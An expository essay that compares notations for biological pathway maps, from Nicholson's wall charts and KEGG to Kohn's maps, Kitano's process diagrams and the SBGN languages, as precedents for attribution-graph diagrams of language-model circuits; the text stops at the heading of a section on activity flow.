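# Biological pathway maps and systems biology notation as precedents for diagrams of neural network circuits

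## What pathway maps show and why neural network researchers face the same task

A pathway map is a drawing of molecular events inside living cells. It shows which molecules turn into others, and which ones speed up, block or switch on others. According to *RuleBender* (Smith, Xu and colleagues, 2012), a paper on software for modelling cells, biology textbooks have included such drawings since at least 1949. Biochemists later enlarged them into posters, and since the 1990s database curators have put them online, where some now cover thousands of molecules.

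In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published similar drawings for a language model, the sort of program behind a chatbot, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They wrote that language models, like organisms, are hard to understand because a simple process (a training algorithm for models, evolution for organisms) has produced very intricate machinery. They compared their tools to the microscope and to neuroscientists' wiring diagrams of the brain. The drawings themselves are probably closer to biochemists' pathway maps, which also join named parts with arrows that mean "produces", "raises" or "lowers". Biologists have also been drawing these maps long enough to have tried several conventions and argued over them.

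### Molecules and what they do to one another

Many of the named parts on a pathway map are proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that determines what it can stick to, or "bind". Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002), in *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, explain that a protein usually binds only one or a few of the many thousands of kinds of molecule it meets. Some of these attachments are brief and others last a long time. Biologists call a group of molecules that stay bound together a complex. Complexes are awkward to draw because two joined proteins can do things that neither does alone, and the person drawing has to choose between a new symbol for the pair and a mark linking the two existing symbols.

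An enzyme is a protein that makes a chemical reaction go faster, often by a factor of a million or more, without itself being used up. The molecule it works on is its substrate. Alberts and colleagues write the simplest case as

E + S → ES → EP → E + P

where the enzyme E binds the substrate S, converts it into the product P while the two are still attached, and then lets go. Hexokinase, for example, binds the sugar glucose and adds a phosphate group (a small cluster of phosphorus and oxygen atoms) to it. The product of one enzyme is often the substrate of the next, and a named series of such steps is a metabolic pathway. Hexokinase performs the first step of glycolysis, the pathway that breaks glucose down.

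Enzymes also act on other proteins. In phosphorylation, an enzyme called a kinase attaches a phosphate group to a protein, which changes how active the protein is, how long it lasts, where in the cell it sits or what it binds. Other enzymes, called phosphatases, remove the group, which is why eCampusOntario's open textbook on cell signalling describes phosphorylation as a molecular switch. In *Comprehensive evaluation of phosphoproteomic-based kinase activity inference*, Müller-Dott, Jaehnig and colleagues (2025) estimate that humans have roughly 540 kinases, which act on 20,000 proteins at more than 350,000 sites, or about 17 sites per protein on average. If each site could be phosphorylated or not independently of the others, a protein with 17 sites would have 2¹⁷ possible forms, or about 131,000, not counting the complexes it might join. Most of those forms may never occur in a cell, but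 a person drawing the protein still has to decide which ones to show.

Cells also control how much of each protein they make. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can read to build a protein or, for some genes, a working RNA molecule. Gene regulation is the control of when and how often the cell reads a gene. Proteins called transcription factors do much of this regulation by binding to DNA near the gene.

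*Comparison of human cell signaling pathway databases* (Chowdhury and Sarkar, 2015) sorts biochemical pathways into three groups: metabolic, signalling and gene regulatory. The difference between metabolic and signalling networks matters most for reading a diagram. In a metabolic network, matter moves along the arrows, so atoms that enter as glucose leave in some other compound. In a signalling network, the arrows show influence. A hormone binds a receptor protein on the cell's surface, the receptor switches on a kinase, the kinase phosphorylates another protein, and some steps later the cell starts to read a gene. None of the hormone's atoms need to reach the gene. Although the arrows in the two kinds of map can look identical, an arrow in a metabolic map therefore usually means "becomes", while one in a signalling map usually means "makes more active".

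### From a network to a drawing

A network, or graph, consists of items, called nodes, and the lines or arrows that join them, called edges. A directed edge has a start and an end. For example, an edge from kinase A to protein B means that A acts on B, but not necessarily that B acts on A. A signed edge also carries a plus for activation or a minus for inhibition. Suppose that C inhibits A, A activates B, and B switches on gene D. The signs multiply (minus times plus times plus gives minus), so more C should make D less active. A computer can make this prediction from a three-row table alone, with each row listing the start, end and sign of one edge.

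Someone drawing a pathway map has to decide what counts as a node, what each kind of line means, and where everything goes. The maps in KEGG, the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, show how much a diagram's meaning depends on these decisions. A group at Kyoto University began the database in 1995. *Toward understanding the origin and evolution of cellular organisms* (Kanehisa, 2019), a short history by KEGG's founder, explains that rectangles stand for gene products, mostly proteins, and circles for other molecules, mostly chemical compounds. On an ordinary metabolic map, the circles show one compound turning into another, and the rectangles show a chain of enzymes. Two neighbouring enzymes in that chain may never touch; they are neighbours because one makes what the other uses. Elsewhere in KEGG, a connection between two proteins can mean that they bind directly, or that one controls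 the gene for the other.

KEGG also has a global map of all metabolism, with about 3,000 compounds and 4,000 groups of enzymes. Enzymes are lines on this map, so the same enzyme is a node on one KEGG map and an edge on another. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who applies the conventions of one map to the other will misread it.

Pathway drawings are also limited by the data behind them. Karp and Paley (1994), in *Representations of Metabolic Knowledge*, were among the first to draw pathways automatically with software, and they found that the task depended closely on what information curators had recorded for each pathway and how they had encoded it. Gaps in knowledge matter just as much. Müller-Dott and colleagues note that biologists can attribute only a small percentage of phosphorylation sites to any kinase, and that many of the sites they can attribute belong to a handful of well-studied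 kinases. A signalling map made from such data will have the most arrows around the kinases that researchers have studied most.

### The wall charts

Donald Nicholson taught bacterial metabolism at the University of Leeds in the 1950s, when biochemists had described dozens of pathways and students were memorising them one at a time. In his memoir *A Lifetime of Metabolism*, Nicholson (2006) compared their position to having a jigsaw puzzle with no picture on the box. In 1955 he used stencils and tracing paper to draw a chart of how the pathways fit together, and had the university's architecture department copy it as a blueprint. Koch-Light Laboratories, a small biochemical firm, printed the chart in 1960. Different colours marked the pathways for amino acids, carbohydrates and lipids, which all connected to a central backbone running from glycolysis through the citric acid cycle to the respiratory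 chain, the steps by which cells get most of their energy from food. Over the next 28 years the chart went through 18 editions and 800,000 copies. Hans Krebs, who had discovered the citric acid cycle, used it as the opening slide of a lecture.

Gerhard Michal, a biochemist at the German firm Boehringer Mannheim, made a rival map in 1965. It came in two parts, one for metabolism and one for larger processes such as those that involve proteins and genes. Its circulation is more than 700,000 copies, according to the online chemistry magazine ChemistryViews. The Beilstein-Institut, a German chemistry foundation, reports that the map measures 1.4 by 1 metres and still hangs in many laboratories. Roche, the drug company that took over Boehringer Mannheim, has stopped updating and distributing it after more than 50 years.

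The early databases copied these charts quite directly. Bono, Ogata and colleagues (1998), in *Reconstruction of Amino Acid Biosynthesis Pathways from the Complete Genome Sequence*, report that the KEGG team organised its metabolic section mainly from Michal's chart and from compilations by the Japanese Biochemical Society. The team drew about 100 diagrams by hand and called the pathways in them "wiring diagrams", a term that now usually means a drawing of what affects what, without rates or quantities. The computer added a link to genomes. KEGG could shade every enzyme whose gene the team had identified in a given organism, so that an unbroken run of shaded boxes meant a working pathway, and a gap meant either a missed gene or a hole in the biochemistry. Because the map laid out consecutive steps, it was easy to see such a gap in the lysine pathway of the bacterium *E. coli*. Bono and colleagues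 proposed that a known enzyme, aspartate aminotransferase, does the missing step as well as its usual job, and they asked experimenters to test the idea.

The charts had critics, including Nicholson himself. He said that some medical students who saw his chart developed "O-Hell Syndrome", the fear that they might have to memorise it. Chowdhury and Sarkar complain that it was difficult to find any particular enzyme on Michal's chart. Nicholson first tried to help medical students with a version that linked more than a hundred enzymes to the inherited diseases that occur when they fail, which gave the students a reason to look at it. Later, from the age of 80, he used his first computer to make "minimaps", each of which covers a single pathway but has room for details such as regulation and location in the cell. He was still unhappy that they showed a moving process as a static picture, so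 he began to animate them. The circulation figures show that people wanted the big charts. Nicholson also cites thousands of mostly enthusiastic messages, but these are weak evidence that students learned more from the charts.

Size has since become a harder limit. Li (2025), in *Circular van Krevelen diagram for visualizing metabolic pathways*, argues that manual layout of a global metabolic map is no longer useful, because computer models of human metabolism typically contain about 4,000 compounds and the Human Metabolome Database lists over 200,000. Li has a stake in this argument, since the paper proposes an automatic layout, but also concedes that decades of work on automatic layouts have produced no widely accepted one.

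### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

A language model takes in text and repeatedly outputs the next word or word fragment. Layers of simple numerical units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, connect the input to the output. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for better parts for their diagrams.

A feature is a direction or unit in a neural network's activity that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of Texas. Researchers name a feature by reading examples of text that activates it, so the name is an interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

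A circuit is a set of features or other components, with their connections, that together produce some behaviour of the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, describes features as the building blocks and circuits as the processes by which they interact.

An attribution graph is narrower, showing which active features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. Its edges have a direction, a sign and a size, so it is closer to a signalling map than to a metabolic one.

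Lindsey and colleagues introduce the idea with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model answers with "Austin". In their diagram, an arrow runs from a box for Dallas features to a box for Texas features. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin". Each box is a supernode, a group of features drawn as one because they play the same role on that prompt. To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, a sort of memorised shortcut, alongside the two-step one.

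That diagram is easy to read because people removed most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that an attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Their software prunes it, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Biologists call such a drawing a hairball. Researchers then reduce it by hand to a few labelled boxes, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "highly distilled and subjectively determined". They also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

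Like biologists, neural network researchers have too many parts and several kinds of influence to show on one flat page. A feature can increase or decrease another feature's activation, act on the output directly, or affect which earlier words the model draws information from, though the graphs leave out this last kind. Some nodes represent only error, the part of the computation that the method could not express in features.

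Neural networks differ from cells in important ways. Researchers can read every number inside a neural network as it runs, which no biologist can do with a cell. But glucose is the same molecule in every laboratory, while Lindsey and colleagues admit that the definition of a feature is still imprecise and changes with their tools.

### The question, and four answers to it

A map records a mechanism if a reader can look up whether one part acts on another. It helps people understand the mechanism if a reader can work out what will happen when somebody removes or swaps a part, as in the Sacramento test. A drawing convention may do one job well and the other badly, and biologists disagree about which job deserves more effort.

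The Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN), a community standard, is meant to give each symbol one agreed meaning so that a stranger can read any diagram. Karp and Paley (1994), in *Automated Drawing of Metabolic Pathways*, kept the knowledge in a stored model, from which software can make many different drawings as readers need them. Advocates of small selective diagrams think that a drawing explains mainly through what its maker leaves out, a view close to the one Nicholson eventually reached with his minimaps. Modellers such as Smith and colleagues would replace arrows with equations or executable rules, because a computer can calculate little from a static diagram, while a simulation can predict how the concentration of each molecule will change over time.

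## The case for one shared notation, from Kohn's maps to SBGN

### One arrow, eight meanings

SBGN's designers were responding to biologists' inconsistent use of symbols, both across diagrams and within a single one. When they published the notation in 2009, they included a chart about cyclins, the proteins that drive cell division, in which the same arrow had eight different meanings. Elsewhere in the literature, they found nine symbols for a single meaning. They also collected five published drawings of the MAP kinase cascade, a signalling chain in which each kinase phosphorylates the next.

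The five drawings hold different amounts of information. The simplest shows only that the proteins are related. The others add, one at a time, the direction of influence, the direction of its effect, the kind of biochemical change and the individual reactions. Much of this variety is harmless, since a biologist may not need the reactions or may not know them. The most detailed drawing has a worse fault, because it uses the same arrowhead for a change of state, for catalysis (an enzyme speeding up a reaction) and for inhibition, as Le Novère (2009) pointed out to a workshop of modellers in *The Systems Biology Graphical Notation*.

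Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist in Tokyo, had made the same complaint a few years earlier. *The Process Diagram*, by Kitano, Matsuoka and colleagues, goes through the arrows in an ordinary diagram of the cascade. One runs from the protein Ras to the protein Raf and seems to mean that Ras activates Raf. Ras actually helps bring Raf to the cell membrane, where other proteins activate it. Two more arrows run from the kinase ERK to two proteins that it activates, but the same drawing could also mean that a complex called ERK splits into two pieces. Another arrow runs from the protein RSK to RSK and means that RSK moves into the nucleus. Biologists can read these arrows correctly because they already know the proteins, but a computer program doesn't know them, and a biologist from another field may not either.

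The people who wanted a standard notation took the electronic circuit diagram as their model. Kitano and colleagues observed that an engineer can build a circuit from the schematic alone. Le Novère attributed this to a small set of simple shapes (fewer than 70 basic symbols), and to manufacturers, publishers and teachers all agreeing to use them. The analogy is imperfect because the person who draws a circuit usually knows what is in it, while biologists often have to draw a network when much of it is still unknown. The first serious attempt at a formal notation addressed this problem.

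### Kohn's molecular interaction maps

Kurt Kohn studied how cells control their division at the US National Cancer Institute. His 1999 paper, *Molecular Interaction Map of the Mammalian Cell Cycle Control and DNA Repair*, lays out the known network on a grid, like a street map. Each molecule appears once. A reader can look up its grid square in an index, then follow the lines that leave the molecule. Each line has a code that leads to a note with the evidence and references.

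The map was large for one person to have compiled by hand. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles*, report that the cell-cycle part alone has 115 molecules, not counting complexes, and 203 interactions. Kohn's notes cite 262 articles.

One of those interactions, M4, appears beside the protein Myc in square C10. Its note reports that Myc and another protein, pRb, both activate E-cadherin, but that their effects are not additive. Kohn concluded that the two probably act at the same site, and perhaps keep an unidentified inhibitor away from it. An arrow could not show all of this, and the uncertainty about the inhibitor matters to anyone planning an experiment.

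To create test material for text-mining software, McIntosh and Curran had an annotator trace 76 of the notes to their source articles. The annotator found 2,004 supporting passages in 78 articles. But no single passage supported the whole of M4's key sentence, and the cited article used slightly different names for the two proteins. A reader could therefore check Kohn's map against the literature, which most pathway drawings don't allow, but doing so was laborious.

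Drawing each molecule only once is hard because a protein can take many forms. Kohn (2001), in *Molecular interaction maps as information organizers and simulation guides*, solved this by drawing the products of an interaction as dots on the interaction lines. A line with an arrowhead at both ends means that two molecules bind reversibly, and a dot on that line stands for the complex they form. Another line can start from the dot, so the map can show complexes of any size. Similarly, a dot on a phosphorylation line stands for the phosphorylated protein.

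Kohn's notation is more compact even in a small case. The kinase Cdk2 can bind cyclin E or cyclin A, and the kinase Cdk1 can bind cyclin A or cyclin B. A drawing with a separate box for every molecule and complex would need nine boxes, five for the proteins and four for the pairs. Kohn's notation uses five names connected by branching lines with dots on them.

Kohn also separated "heuristic" maps from "explicit" ones. On a heuristic map, a line means that an interaction can happen, and a reader assumes that it does not depend on the molecules' other interactions unless a symbol marks a dependency. An explicit map has to show every reaction in the model. Suppose that protein A, once phosphorylated (Ap), phosphorylates protein B. The heuristic map needs one enzyme line. The explicit map spells out

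Ap + B ⇌ ApB → Ap + Bp

with one rate constant for the binding, one for the release and one for the conversion. A simulation program can take a list of such reactions as its input, so the biologist need not write out the differential equations.

Kohn kept the looser kind because biologists often do not know the order in which a complex assembles, or how one modification affects another. Even if they did, drawing every combination would take far too much space.

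Five years later, the group redefined the distinction between heuristic and explicit. *Depicting combinatorial complexity with the molecular interaction map notation* (Kohn, Aladjem and colleagues, 2006) treated them as two ways of reading the same notation and added a third, "combinatorial". If one line joins A to B and another joins B to C, the explicit reading allows only the pairs A:B and B:C. The combinatorial reading also allows all three to bind together, while the heuristic reading leaves open whether they can. The mapmaker has to state which reading applies.

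One drawing now has three meanings depending on its caption, which is odd for a notation that was supposed to end ambiguity. But since readers can find the right meaning in the caption, this does much less harm than the arrow with eight meanings, which came with no key.

### Kitano's process diagrams

Kitano, Funahashi and Matsuoka (2005), in *Using process diagrams for the graphical representation of biological networks*, made the opposite choice and repeated a molecule for each of its states, so an unphosphorylated protein has one box and the phosphorylated protein has another. A filled arrow between them means that the first turns into the second, and an open arrow means that a molecule moves to another part of the cell. Other lines point at these changes, never at a molecule, and end in a circle to show promotion or a bar to show inhibition.

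The notation therefore has no arrow for "activates." Kitano and colleagues defend this choice with the example of M-phase promoting factor, a complex that helps start cell division. The kinase Wee1 adds phosphate groups at two sites on the complex, and the kinase CAK adds one at a third. The complex stays inactive until the phosphatase Cdc25 removes the two groups that Wee1 added. They argue that if arrows meant activation, only Cdc25 could have one. A mapmaker could show Wee1 as an inhibitor, but the drawing would still leave out the sequence of events that activates the complex.

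Kitano's group also had a drawing program called CellDesigner. They used it to map signalling from the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein that responds to a growth signal outside the cell. *Circuit diagrams for biological networks* (Kohn and Aladjem, 2006) reports that the map has 211 reactions and 322 molecular species, meaning distinct forms of molecules and complexes.

Each group criticized the other's maps. Kohn and Aladjem found it difficult to survey everything that one protein does on a process diagram, because the protein appears in so many places. A reader must also compare tiny symbols on two boxes to see what a kinase has changed. The EGFR map had plenty of references, but Kohn and Aladjem could not easily find the evidence for a particular reaction. Kitano and colleagues complained that nobody had software for drawing Kohn maps efficiently, and that the maps did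 not show events in order.

The lack of software was a matter of funding and effort and could be fixed, but the other complaints follow from the designs of the two notations. Kohn and colleagues showed this by redrawing one of Kitano's EGFR diagrams in their own notation. They kept the same reactions, with a few minor exceptions, and reduced the result to a table of 29 numbered interactions that a program could simulate. Both notations could record the same knowledge, but Kohn's made it easier to look up what a given protein interacts with, while Kitano's made it easier to follow the order of events.

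### Why none of the early notations became the standard

Both groups thought their notation could be the standard. Kohn, Aladjem and colleagues wrote in *Molecular interaction maps of bioregulatory networks* that they felt confident theirs was suitable. Other researchers had published at least three more proposals in 2000 and 2001. Another group, in Edinburgh, added symbols for AND, OR and NOT to Kitano's process diagrams, so that a map could show whether a reaction needs two proteins together or either one alone. They called this the Edinburgh Pathway Notation (EPN).

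Le Novère listed many reasons why Kohn's and Kitano's notations had not been suitable. The technical reasons were incomplete definitions, gaps in the biochemistry they covered, and graphs that readers could interpret in more than one way. The social reasons were that neither notation had a community behind it, a systematic way to report and fix errors, or endorsement from the people who wrote software or read the maps. There was also no software support apart from CellDesigner.

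Le Novère was promoting a competitor, so this list is hardly neutral. The social reasons are still persuasive, because a determined group could have repaired the technical faults. Several of SBGN's designers had already worked on a shared file format for models, and had concluded that a standard is extremely hard to establish unless someone organises a community and builds consensus.

### How the designers built SBGN

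Kitano started the SBGN project in 2005, and Kohn joined it. The first complete version appeared in 2009 with 39 authors, including biochemists, modellers and computer scientists. SBGN kept both men's approaches as separate languages and added a third. The process description language (PD) descends largely from Kitano's diagrams and the entity relationship language (ER) from Kohn's, while the activity flow language (AF) resembles the informal drawings that biologists already made.

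The designers agreed on a list of principles and put them in rough order of precedence. The notation should:

1. be free of intellectual property restrictions;
2. be consistent and unambiguous, both in its grammar and in its meaning;
3. cover the common kinds of biological objects, their properties and their interactions;
4. keep the number of symbols and rules to a minimum, so that people can learn it;
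5. be visually consistent and concise, with symbols that readers can tell apart;
6. support modules, to help with large diagrams;
7. let software generate diagrams from mathematical models.

Ease of learning comes fourth, behind precision and coverage, so if a simpler symbol could be read in two ways, the designers should choose the more complicated one. A textbook author would probably have ranked these goals differently.

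SBGN also restricts what can carry meaning to the types of nodes and edges and how they are connected. Colour, shading, pattern, line thickness and a symbol's position on the page have no meaning, so two drawings can look quite different and still be the same SBGN map.

Most of the designers' reasons for this were about copying. Photocopying or faxing a diagram removes its colours, and shrinking it makes thick and dashed lines hard to tell from ordinary ones. All of these are also hard to keep consistent by hand. Faxing matters less now than it did in 2009, but people still print in black and white, and many readers are colour-blind. The designers gave no comparable reason for excluding position, but the benefit is fairly clear, since a person or a program can then rearrange a map without changing what it means.

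The rule allows colour. The designers' own example of a nerve junction uses blue for catalysed reactions, orange for transport and green for the proteins that contract muscle, with a warning that the colours must not affect the interpretation. Kohn's group had the same policy. They coloured inhibitory steps red, which only repeated what the line endings already showed, but it let a reader count the red steps along a route to find the overall effect, which is negative if the number is odd.

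SBGN gives up the kind of meaning that Nicholson's wall chart put into its layout and colours. A mapmaker can still add such meaning, but readers cannot count on it, and software that redraws the map is free to discard it. SBGN's layout rules concern legibility. For example, the current specification includes requirements about overlapping nodes and recommends avoiding crossed edges.

### Levels, versions and the current specification

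SBGN's designers chose to develop the notation in levels, each a set of features that the community agrees is enough for a reasonable range of tasks. *Systems biology graphical notation* (Balci, Rougny and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original explanation that a perfect and complete language would have required foresight that "sadly, none of the authors possesses", and that most newcomers would have avoided it as too complicated. If people cannot agree on a feature that is not critical, they postpone it. Within a level, new versions may add symbols or clarify definitions, but any map valid under an earlier version should stay valid.

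The newest specification is PD Level 1 Version 2.1, which Balci and colleagues published online on 23 January 2026. It follows versions 1.0 to 1.3 and 2.0. The changes are modest and include tidier terminology and structure, clarified content, and updated figures and rules.

After 17 years, PD is still at Level 1. This is partly good, since a standard is less useful if it changes often, but it also shows how slow agreement can be. In 2009 the designers named the creation and destruction of cell compartments as a challenge for future levels, and the 2026 specification still lists changes to compartments among its postponed issues. It also lists molecules that span several compartments, which are common in cells because many receptors sit across a membrane.

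### The objection that formal notation is too detailed

The sharpest criticism of process diagrams came before SBGN had a specification. In *Depicting signaling cascades*, a 2006 letter to the journal that had published Kitano's notation, Blinov, Yang and colleagues examined one of his EGFR diagrams, which shows 18 molecular species and 32 reactions, all from interactions among five proteins. The numbers stay this small only under some strong assumptions, for example that no more than one adapter protein attaches to a pair of receptors at a time. When they relaxed the assumptions, the same five proteins produced 356 species and 3,749 reactions, too many to draw or read usefully.

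Their alternative was to draw rules. In one rule, the protein Grb2 binds to the receptor EGFR at a particular site whenever that site carries a phosphate group, regardless of what else is attached to the receptor. This rule, drawn as a single picture, generates 312 of the reactions.

Kitano's group replied in the same correspondence that the notation doesn't dictate what a mapmaker should include. Their large EGFR map included interactions that experiments had confirmed and left out those that were merely possible. They also said that experimenters need a separate place on the map for each state so they can display their measurements. A rule doesn't provide these places until someone expands it into individual states. The group said software would have to make the large maps manageable.

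I think most of this reply holds up, but it leaves a gap.

If a map has no box for some form of EGFR, a reader cannot tell whether experiments ruled that form out, nobody looked for it, or the mapmaker ran out of room. PD partly fixes this with one glyph for a process that the mapmaker has omitted and another for a process that is uncertain. Both glyphs represent steps between boxes already on the map, so a mapmaker cannot use them to mark a missing box.

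By 2009 the SBGN designers had acknowledged that trying to show every possible reaction in one diagram is often futile and usually ends in a jumble. This was one of their reasons for having three languages, which let a mapmaker leave out either the separate states or the biochemical detail.

### The objection that it is too specialised

Readers also have to learn a formal notation, and its designers have not always been convincing about how easy that is. Kohn and colleagues described their maps as "self-explanatory when one is familiar with the notation", but that is true of any notation.

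Le Novère, one of SBGN's designers, counted 32 symbols in Process Description and 21 in Entity Relationship, well below the 70 or so of electronics, and promised a smooth learning curve. The three SBGN languages share symbols wherever they share a concept. The designers expected biologists to manage with several types of diagram, as software engineers already do. These are reasonable arguments about how much a reader has to memorise, but they don't show that a biologist who has memorised the symbols can follow a large map.

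The Edinburgh group, which had tried to draw large maps, was less optimistic. In *The mEPN scheme*, Freeman, Raza and colleagues (2010) report that Kitano-style diagrams were not always easy to interpret, and that the notation was hard to use and lacked some of the concepts they needed. Their modified version of EPN, called mEPN, relies more on text. A phosphorylated protein has "[P]" after its name, and each type of process is a small circle with a code of one to three letters. mEPN has 31 symbols for processes alone, almost as many as Le Novère counted in the whole of PD, so any gain in readability must come from the labels rather than from having fewer symbols.

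Freeman and a co-author, Peter Ghazal, were also among the 39 authors of SBGN. Nine months after SBGN appeared, they published mEPN as a contribution to the debate over standards and wrote that it had important advantages over the other proposed schemes.

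## Three SBGN languages as three levels of abstraction

A box labelled "ERK" means something different in each SBGN language. In PD it stands for ERK molecules in one particular state, in ER for ERK molecules in general, and in AF for something that ERK does. SBGN's designers illustrated this by drawing the same small system in all three languages. In that system, the kinase MEK phosphorylates ERK, the next kinase in the MAP kinase cascade, at two amino acids, a threonine and a tyrosine. The laboratory compound U0126 prevents this by binding MEK.

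### Process description: a box for each state

PD has two main kinds of node. An entity pool node stands for a population of identical molecules, such as all the ERK in a cell that has a phosphate on its tyrosine but none on its threonine. The node's shape shows whether the molecules are proteins, small chemicals, pieces of DNA or RNA, or complexes. Small labels on its border, called state variables, record details such as phosphates. A process node stands for an event that turns some pools into others.

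Two kinds of arc show the flow of material. A consumption arc runs from a pool to the process that uses it up, and a production arc runs from a process to the pool it adds to. Most other arcs show control. They run from a pool to a process and mean that the pool speeds the process up, slows it down, catalyses it or is necessary for it. No arc in PD runs directly from one protein to another.

The PD map of the example has four boxes for ERK: one with no phosphate, one with a phosphate on the threonine only, one with a phosphate on the tyrosine only, and one with both. Four phosphorylation processes connect them, because there are two routes from no phosphate to both, each with two steps. MEK catalyses all four. In a fifth process, MEK and U0126 bind to form a complex. That makes seven pools and five processes, and a complete drawing needs more. *Design considerations for representing systems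 biology information* (Schreiber and Czauderna, 2022) describes a ready-made phosphorylation template that also includes ATP, the small molecule that supplies the phosphate, and ADP, which is left after ATP gives it up.

The PD map contains no inhibition arc, although U0126 is an inhibitor. U0126 acts by binding free MEK into a complex, and only free MEK has arcs to the phosphorylation processes. Readers can deduce the inhibition by tracing what happens to MEK, but they will miss it if they only scan the map for the inhibition symbol.

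A reader can use a PD map to list every reaction and the order in which reactions can follow one another, but not their rates. The map shows what happens to molecules, but it cannot express some facts about their properties. For example, PD can show a hormone binding its receptor, but the mapmaker needs extra markup to add that the bound receptor is more active than the free one.

### How the number of boxes grows

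Four boxes for one protein are manageable, but each additional site doubles the number, so a protein with n independent sites has 2ⁿ forms. A single phosphate can be added at any of the n sites, and each of the other n − 1 sites can be with or without a phosphate, so there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps that add one. Drawing the removal of phosphates as well would double that number.

| Sites | Forms | Steps that add one phosphate | Forms if the sites fill in a fixed order |
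|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 11 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 1,114,112 | 18 |

Biologists call this growth combinatorial explosion. The last row uses the average number of sites on a human protein. The last column drops the assumption that sites are filled independently. If a kinase always fills them in the same order, a protein with n sites has only n + 1 forms, and its PD map stays small.

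### Entity relationship: one box and independent statements

ER avoids the explosion by describing what can happen to a molecule without listing its possible states. ERK appears once, with a state variable for each site. The lines attached to it mainly represent statements and influences. A statement is something that can be true or false, such as "A can bind B" (an interaction) or "this site can carry a phosphate" (an assignment). An influence is the effect of something true on a statement or another influence. As on Kohn's maps, a black dot on a statement's line stands for all the cases in which the statement is true, and an influence can start from that dot.

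In words, an ER map of the example could contain these statements and influences:

- ERK's threonine can carry a phosphate.
- ERK's tyrosine can carry a phosphate.
- MEK promotes phosphorylation of the threonine.
- MEK promotes phosphorylation of the tyrosine.
- U0126 can bind MEK.
- MEK that has bound U0126 does not promote either phosphorylation.

The line about the threonine doesn't specify the tyrosine's state, so it applies to ERK whether or not the tyrosine is phosphorylated. Two assignments therefore replace four boxes in PD, and ten would replace 1,024. In the ER specification, Sorokin, Le Novère and colleagues (2015) suggest thinking of each relationship as the conclusion of one experiment in one article. This is convenient for mapmakers because experimenters usually report that a kinase acts on a site without checking every combination of states at the protein's other sites.

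Their worked example shows how much a small ER map can contain. It describes a family of receptors that includes EGFR. A growth factor binds the receptor, two receptors pair up, their kinase regions become active, and the receptors phosphorylate themselves at two sites. The map has two types of molecule and nine lines (two interactions, three assignments and four influences), but it allows 153 kinds of molecule and complex. Each receptor has three properties with two possible values (an active kinase region or not, and a phosphate or not at each site), so it has 2³ = 8 forms. The total is made up of:

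- 8 single receptors without growth factor, and 8 with it;
- 36 pairs without growth factor, since 8 forms make 8 × 9 / 2 different pairs;
- 64 pairs with one growth factor, since the two receptors are now distinguishable and there are 8 × 8 combinations;
- 36 pairs with two growth factors;
- the free growth factor itself.

The map also helps a reader predict the effect of an intervention. If an experimenter blocks one phosphorylation site, each receptor has four forms instead of eight, and the total falls to 45 kinds. Blocking the activation of the kinase region also prevents both phosphorylations, so only 6 kinds remain.

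The main drawback of ER is that its maps don't show the order of events. The statements about ERK, for example, don't show whether the threonine or the tyrosine is phosphorylated first. A mapmaker who knows that one phosphorylation requires the other can add an influence to express this, but the reader then has to work out the sequence from a set of dependencies.

Independence also makes ordinary chemical reactions hard to represent. If C converts A into B, and a map expresses this as two independent statements, "C promotes the loss of A" and "C promotes the appearance of B", then the map allows B to appear without any loss of A. The 2015 specification fixed this with a forked arc whose branches take effect together. A PD map doesn't need this because a single process node both consumes A and produces B.

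Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that ER maps are much easier to draw than PD maps but harder to read and analyse, because ER, like Kohn's heuristic maps, treats everything as independent unless an arc shows otherwise. Few readers would infer 153 complexes from nine lines. The convention also does not distinguish untested effects from absent ones. If nobody has tested whether the tyrosine affects the threonine, the map has no arc between them, and a reader who takes the convention literally will conclude that there is no effect.

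### Rule-based modelling

Rule-based modelling uses the same idea in a form that a computer can run. Modellers write rules, like Blinov's rule for Grb2 binding EGFR, in a language such as Kappa or BioNetGen. A rule for ERK might let MEK add a phosphate to a threonine that has none. Smith and colleagues call the threonine's state the reaction centre, because the rule changes it. They call anything that must be present but stays the same the reaction context. The rule leaves out the tyrosine, so the program applies it whatever state the tyrosine is in. Ten such rules can replace the 5,120 steps in the table.

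BioNetGen can expand the rules into a full network. It starts with the molecules that the modeller lists, applies every rule that fits, adds the products to the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears or the modeller stops it. If the full network would be too large, a "network-free" method tracks individual molecules and applies the rules to them directly, without listing all the possible forms. Simulating a model with either method also requires a rate for each rule. ER influences have no rates, so an ER map is a natural way to draw a rule-based model but can't replace it. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology*, an overview of modelling standards, matches ER to rule-based models, PD to models of chemical kinetics and AF to qualitative models.

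Rule-based models are also hard to check. Smith and colleagues interviewed modellers and found that individual rules were easy to write, but the implications of a set of rules were often hard to grasp, especially if somebody else had written it. Their users said that in almost all the interesting errors, the code was valid but did not describe the system the modeller intended. For example, one rule might create an unwanted complex, or several rules might interact to produce an unwanted effect. In a PD map, the unwanted complex would have its own box, where somebody might notice it. Smith and colleagues responded by building software that draws the rules automatically.

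### Activity flow: what affects what

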